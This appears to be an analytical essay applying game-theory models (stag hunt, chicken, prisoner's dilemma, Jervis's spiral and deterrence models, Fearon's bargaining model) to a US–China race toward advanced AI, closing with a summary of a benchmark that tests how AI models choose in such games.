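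Copying the rival looks best if A can see B's move and respond before B's lead becomes decisive. B then has to choose between mutual restraint and mutual racing, and prefers restraint in all three games. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) pointed out that only a state that can survive being cheated can safely wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could let an aggressor reveal himself before acting because it was an island with stable politics, while Austria could not because it had strong neighbours on every side.

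Americans later disagreed about which position they were in. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States could safely fall behind for a while, whereas advocates thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. A laggard in superintelligence would be in Austria's position if a lead of months might be decisive, as Aschenbrenner claims. Its position would be closer to Britain's if Pimpale is right that turning a sufficient lead into a breakout would take two to five years.

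### Frightened rivals and ambitious ones

Scholars of war have long argued over a similar choice between firmness and conciliation. Jervis describes two models of how wars start. In the spiral model, two states could settle their differences but exaggerate each other's hostility, and each side's threats confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, an aggressor underestimates other states' willingness to fight and is encouraged by their concessions. Jervis associates the spiral model with the First World War and the deterrence model with the Second, though he thinks neither war fits exactly.

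The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. The "Deterrence Model"* says both models describe a government that expects its policy to improve the other side's behaviour but instead makes it worse. The mistaken policy is punishment in a spiral and appeasement in a failure of deterrence.

Jervis thinks supporters of the two models disagree mainly about the rival's intentions, not theory. Suppose a government knows that it is in either a stag hunt or a game of chicken, and must commit to either restraint or racing. Using the payoffs in the table, restraint gets it 70 in the stag hunt and 40 in chicken, while racing gets it 40 and 80. Restraint is better if the chance of a stag hunt is above 57 percent. An adviser who put the chance at 65 percent would recommend conciliation, and one who put it at 50 percent would recommend firmness, even if they agreed about everything else.

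According to the handout, concessions are riskier when the rival knows it is an aggressor, has illegitimate claims, is strong, or wants something that would help it take more. Computing power is a clear example of the last, since whoever has more of it can build better AI and use that to get further ahead. But some aggressive states don't see themselves as aggressors and take firmness as unprovoked malice, so threatening them may be more dangerous than conceding.

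Governments also misjudge one another. Jervis thinks they overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because they assume others can see that their own motives are peaceful. He cites the American official Richard Perle, who said that a country in doubt about Soviet intentions should arm, because the only loss would be money if the Soviet Union turned out to be peaceful. In the stag hunt, though, the country would get 40 instead of 70, because a peaceful rival would respond by arming too.

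Yet rising hostility doesn't prove that two states are in a spiral. Japan and the United States exchanged worsening threats through the 1930s, ending in the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor. Jervis thinks the threats mostly revealed an existing conflict, since Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred war to letting Japan keep it. Growing suspicion between Washington and Beijing over AI is therefore consistent with either model.

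Acemoglu (2023) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that can lead to conflict. Mistrust is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities, misperception is an imperfect view of its actions, and misunderstanding is uncertainty about its beliefs. Inspections of data centres mainly reduce misperception. They can't show whether a government would race if it were sure of winning, or whether it believes the other side's assurances.

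### Policies that survive a wrong guess

A government that can't tell which game it is in can still look for a policy that does tolerably well in all of them. Jervis advises states to design policies that will not fail disastrously if their assumptions are wrong. Such a policy would combine threats and a visible willingness to fight with reassurance and attention to the other side's interests. He admits this is difficult and that neither governments nor scholars have fully worked out how to do it.

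Verification with modest penalties is one candidate. Suppose it leads to mutual restraint in all three games, but its burden on each side, in money and lost secrecy, is 5 greater than that of reassurance alone. It is then worth 65 in every game. Reassurance alone is worth 70 in the stag hunt and 60 in the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, a generous assumption is that reassurance alone changes nothing and leaves each side with 58.

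Suppose a government puts the chance of a stag hunt at 50 percent, a prisoner's dilemma at 30 percent and chicken at 20 percent. Reassurance alone, which suits the most likely game, is worth 64.6 on average, slightly less than the 65 from verification with penalties. Binding itself to restraint would be worth 55, and binding itself to race 54.

The answer changes if the government is more certain which game it is playing. When the other two games are equally likely, reassurance alone is the better policy if the chance of a stag hunt is above about 55 percent. The government should bind itself to restraint only if that chance is above 83 percent, and should bind itself to race only if the chance of chicken is above 50 percent.

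The payoff lost by using penalties matters just as much. If it were 10 instead of 5, reassurance alone would be better whenever the chance of a stag hunt was above 9 percent. But if reassurance led both sides to race in chicken, its payoff there would be 25, and its average payoff in the first example would fall from 64.6 to 58.

Penalties can also make things worse if they begin before the countries trust each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, two countries that both raced would each get 45 after the penalty, compared with 60 without the scheme. In the stag hunt, they would each get 25 instead of 40. The inspectors should therefore be able to show that each side is complying before the penalties begin.

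Another way to hedge is to reduce the harm of being cheated. During the conflict over white rule in Rhodesia, one proposal would have guaranteed fair payment for the property of whites who left. Jervis explained why this might persuade them to stay, since nobody would need to rush to sell before everyone else did. If a similar guarantee raised S by 15 in the running example, the belief threshold in the stag hunt would fall from 67 to 33 percent. It would also make racing rarer in chicken, as a promise of decent treatment for the loser does, but it would not change the outcome of the prisoner's dilemma.

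### Every deal has to be bargained over

Asking which game the rivals are in may be a mistake. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that nearly all attempts at cooperation between states have the same structure, in which states first bargain over which of many possible treaties to adopt and then must enforce it. A game with one cooperative move leaves out the bargaining. Fearon suspects that scholars find it hard to assign payoffs in these games partly because the games are poor models of the choices leaders face.

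In his own model, two states must choose between two agreements, and each prefers a different one. Both hold out until one gives in, and both are worse off without an agreement while they wait. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen agreement, where either can cheat for a time before the other notices.

As in other repeated games, states that care more about the future find it easier to enforce an agreement. But they also have more reason to hold out for the better deal, since they will enjoy it for longer. If they don't agree at once, the expected delay is

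(x − y) / (r × (1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)))

Here x and y are one state's yearly shares, out of a total of 1, under the deal it prefers and the deal it doesn't. The two states lose c1 and c2 a year without an agreement, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. In Fearon's example, the winner of the bargaining gets everything, each state loses 5 a year without an agreement, and r is 10 percent, so the expected delay is one year. At a discount rate of 1 percent, it would be ten years.

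This is a serious problem for an agreement on advanced AI, which might settle each side's share of computing power, wealth and influence for centuries. The leading state would want to keep its lead, and the state behind would want to catch up. The AI Futures Project's recommended scenario has China closing much of the gap in computing power, and agreeing on that shift could be harder than verifying it. If AGI were three years away and the average delay were ten years, the states would probably fail to agree in time.

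Racing would harm both states while they argued, though, and greater harm makes states settle sooner. With a discount rate of 1 percent, the yearly harm from having no agreement would have to rise from 5 to 50 to bring the expected delay back to one year. It might be that high if both sides thought the race very likely to end in loss of control, but not if only their scientists feared that outcome.

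Hard bargaining also makes an agreement harder to enforce, because the side with the worse deal has more to gain by cheating. Suppose a state that cheats while the other complies gains 2 a year, each state loses 0.5 a year without an agreement, and the discount rate r is 10 percent. By Fearon's formula, an equal split would hold even if cheating went unnoticed for 5.1 years, but a split of 90 to 10 would hold only if cheating were noticed within about 2.7 years. A leader that insisted on most of the benefits would therefore need inspectors who could detect cheating sooner.

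The model also predicts that states won't bargain seriously if they expect that nobody could enforce an agreement. They would have no reason to argue over terms, and may sign something vague for political purposes. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 fits this description, though it would also fit the first stage of a serious negotiation.

Fearon combines the simple games rather than replacing them. He models enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma and calls chicken a minimal model of bargaining. The two questions about temptation and fear also help governments decide what kind of agreement they need. If both sides prefer mutual racing to every possible deal, they have nothing to bargain over. If neither would race against a restrained rival, they can spend less effort on penalties.

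The model's long delays also depend on allowing only two possible deals. When states can split the difference and know each other's costs, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. Fearon says theory gives no clear prediction when states are unsure of those costs. He also notes that an obvious compromise, such as equal shares, could speed up agreement.

A shorter agreement might help too, because in his model states settle sooner when the benefits last only a fixed time. Rivals might find a two-year limit on the largest training runs easier to negotiate than a permanent division of computing power. This works only if they don't treat the first agreement as a precedent for the next.

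Deadlines can also force a decision. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American delegation's authority from Congress was due to expire. In AI, the deadline is the point when one side's lead becomes permanent, and the rivals may not know they are close to it.

### Descriptions that change the game

The way people describe a rivalry can also influence its outcome. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and on that comparison Britain should build. Jervis noticed that it left out the possibility that neither would. People who argue that a country must build superintelligence because somebody else will do so anyway leave out the same possibility.

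Jervis also explains how suspicion can be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt. If one hunter says he doubts the others, they become more likely to expect him to desert and therefore to desert themselves, which makes his doubt more reasonable. In the running example, a country that thinks its rival is 75 percent likely to hold back expects 57.5 from restraint and 55 from racing. If speeches about an unavoidable race lower that estimate to 60 percent and nothing else changes, the country expects 50 from restraint and 52 from racing, so it races.

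Speeches that describe the race as inevitable would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides would race anyway. In chicken, they might persuade the rival to give way, so a government that thinks it is playing chicken has a reason to make them. They will do the most damage if the game is actually a stag hunt.

Even the name of a game can affect how people play it. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had American students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under one of two names. About two-thirds cooperated in the first round of the "Community Game", compared with about one-third in the "Wall Street Game". The payoffs were the same, so the name probably changed what the players expected of each other or what they thought was appropriate. However, the stakes were small, and officials have more time and information than students.

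### AI models in the same games

Governments may increasingly ask AI systems for advice in such situations, and *GT-HarmBench* tests how models choose in them. The paper used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to decide which games could represent each of 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository. The model classed 604 as strategic problems involving several actors and matched them to an average of three of the six games each. So a written description of a risk often leaves it unclear which game applies.

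GPT-5.1 then wrote a story for each match, and 1,535 stories passed a check for realism and correct payoffs. In one of them, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Fifteen models each played both sides, choosing each side's move without seeing the other's.

The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 47 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas, 57 percent of the stag hunts and 77 percent of the chicken games. The average across all six games was 61 percent. The chicken figure is inflated because the scoring often treated one side giving way as equal to mutual restraint. Results also varied widely between models. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus reached the best joint outcome 98 percent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent. GPT-5.2 reached it 59 percent of the time there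 but only 31 percent in the stag hunt, where neither side had any temptation to race.

The description affected the models' choices too. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of best joint outcomes fell by 10.6 percentage points on average, with drops of 15 to 30 points for several models and close to zero for others. When they removed the story and left only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the models chose the selfish equilibrium about 91 percent of the time. A government that asked a model for advice could therefore get a different answer by turning its problem into a payoff table.

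The researchers also tested six of the models on versions of the stories with added remedies. A trusted mediator that privately recommended a move to each side raised the share of games reaching the best joint outcome by 31 percentage points, more than any other remedy. Contracts raised it by only 3 points overall. In chicken, contracts and non-binding messages both did harm. Models that learned the other side would swerve often drove straight on, and the share of games ending in a collision rose from 6 percent to 38 percent with contracts and 26 percent with messages. This fits the running payoffs, under which a player who expects the other to swerve does best by driving straight on.

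These results are limited evidence about how real advisers would perform. Each model played against itself, and results were 6 points lower on average when different models played each other. Newer systems have replaced most of the models tested. The remedies were only text added to the story, so a model could take the mediator's honesty for granted. Washington and Beijing would first have to find a mediator both trusted.
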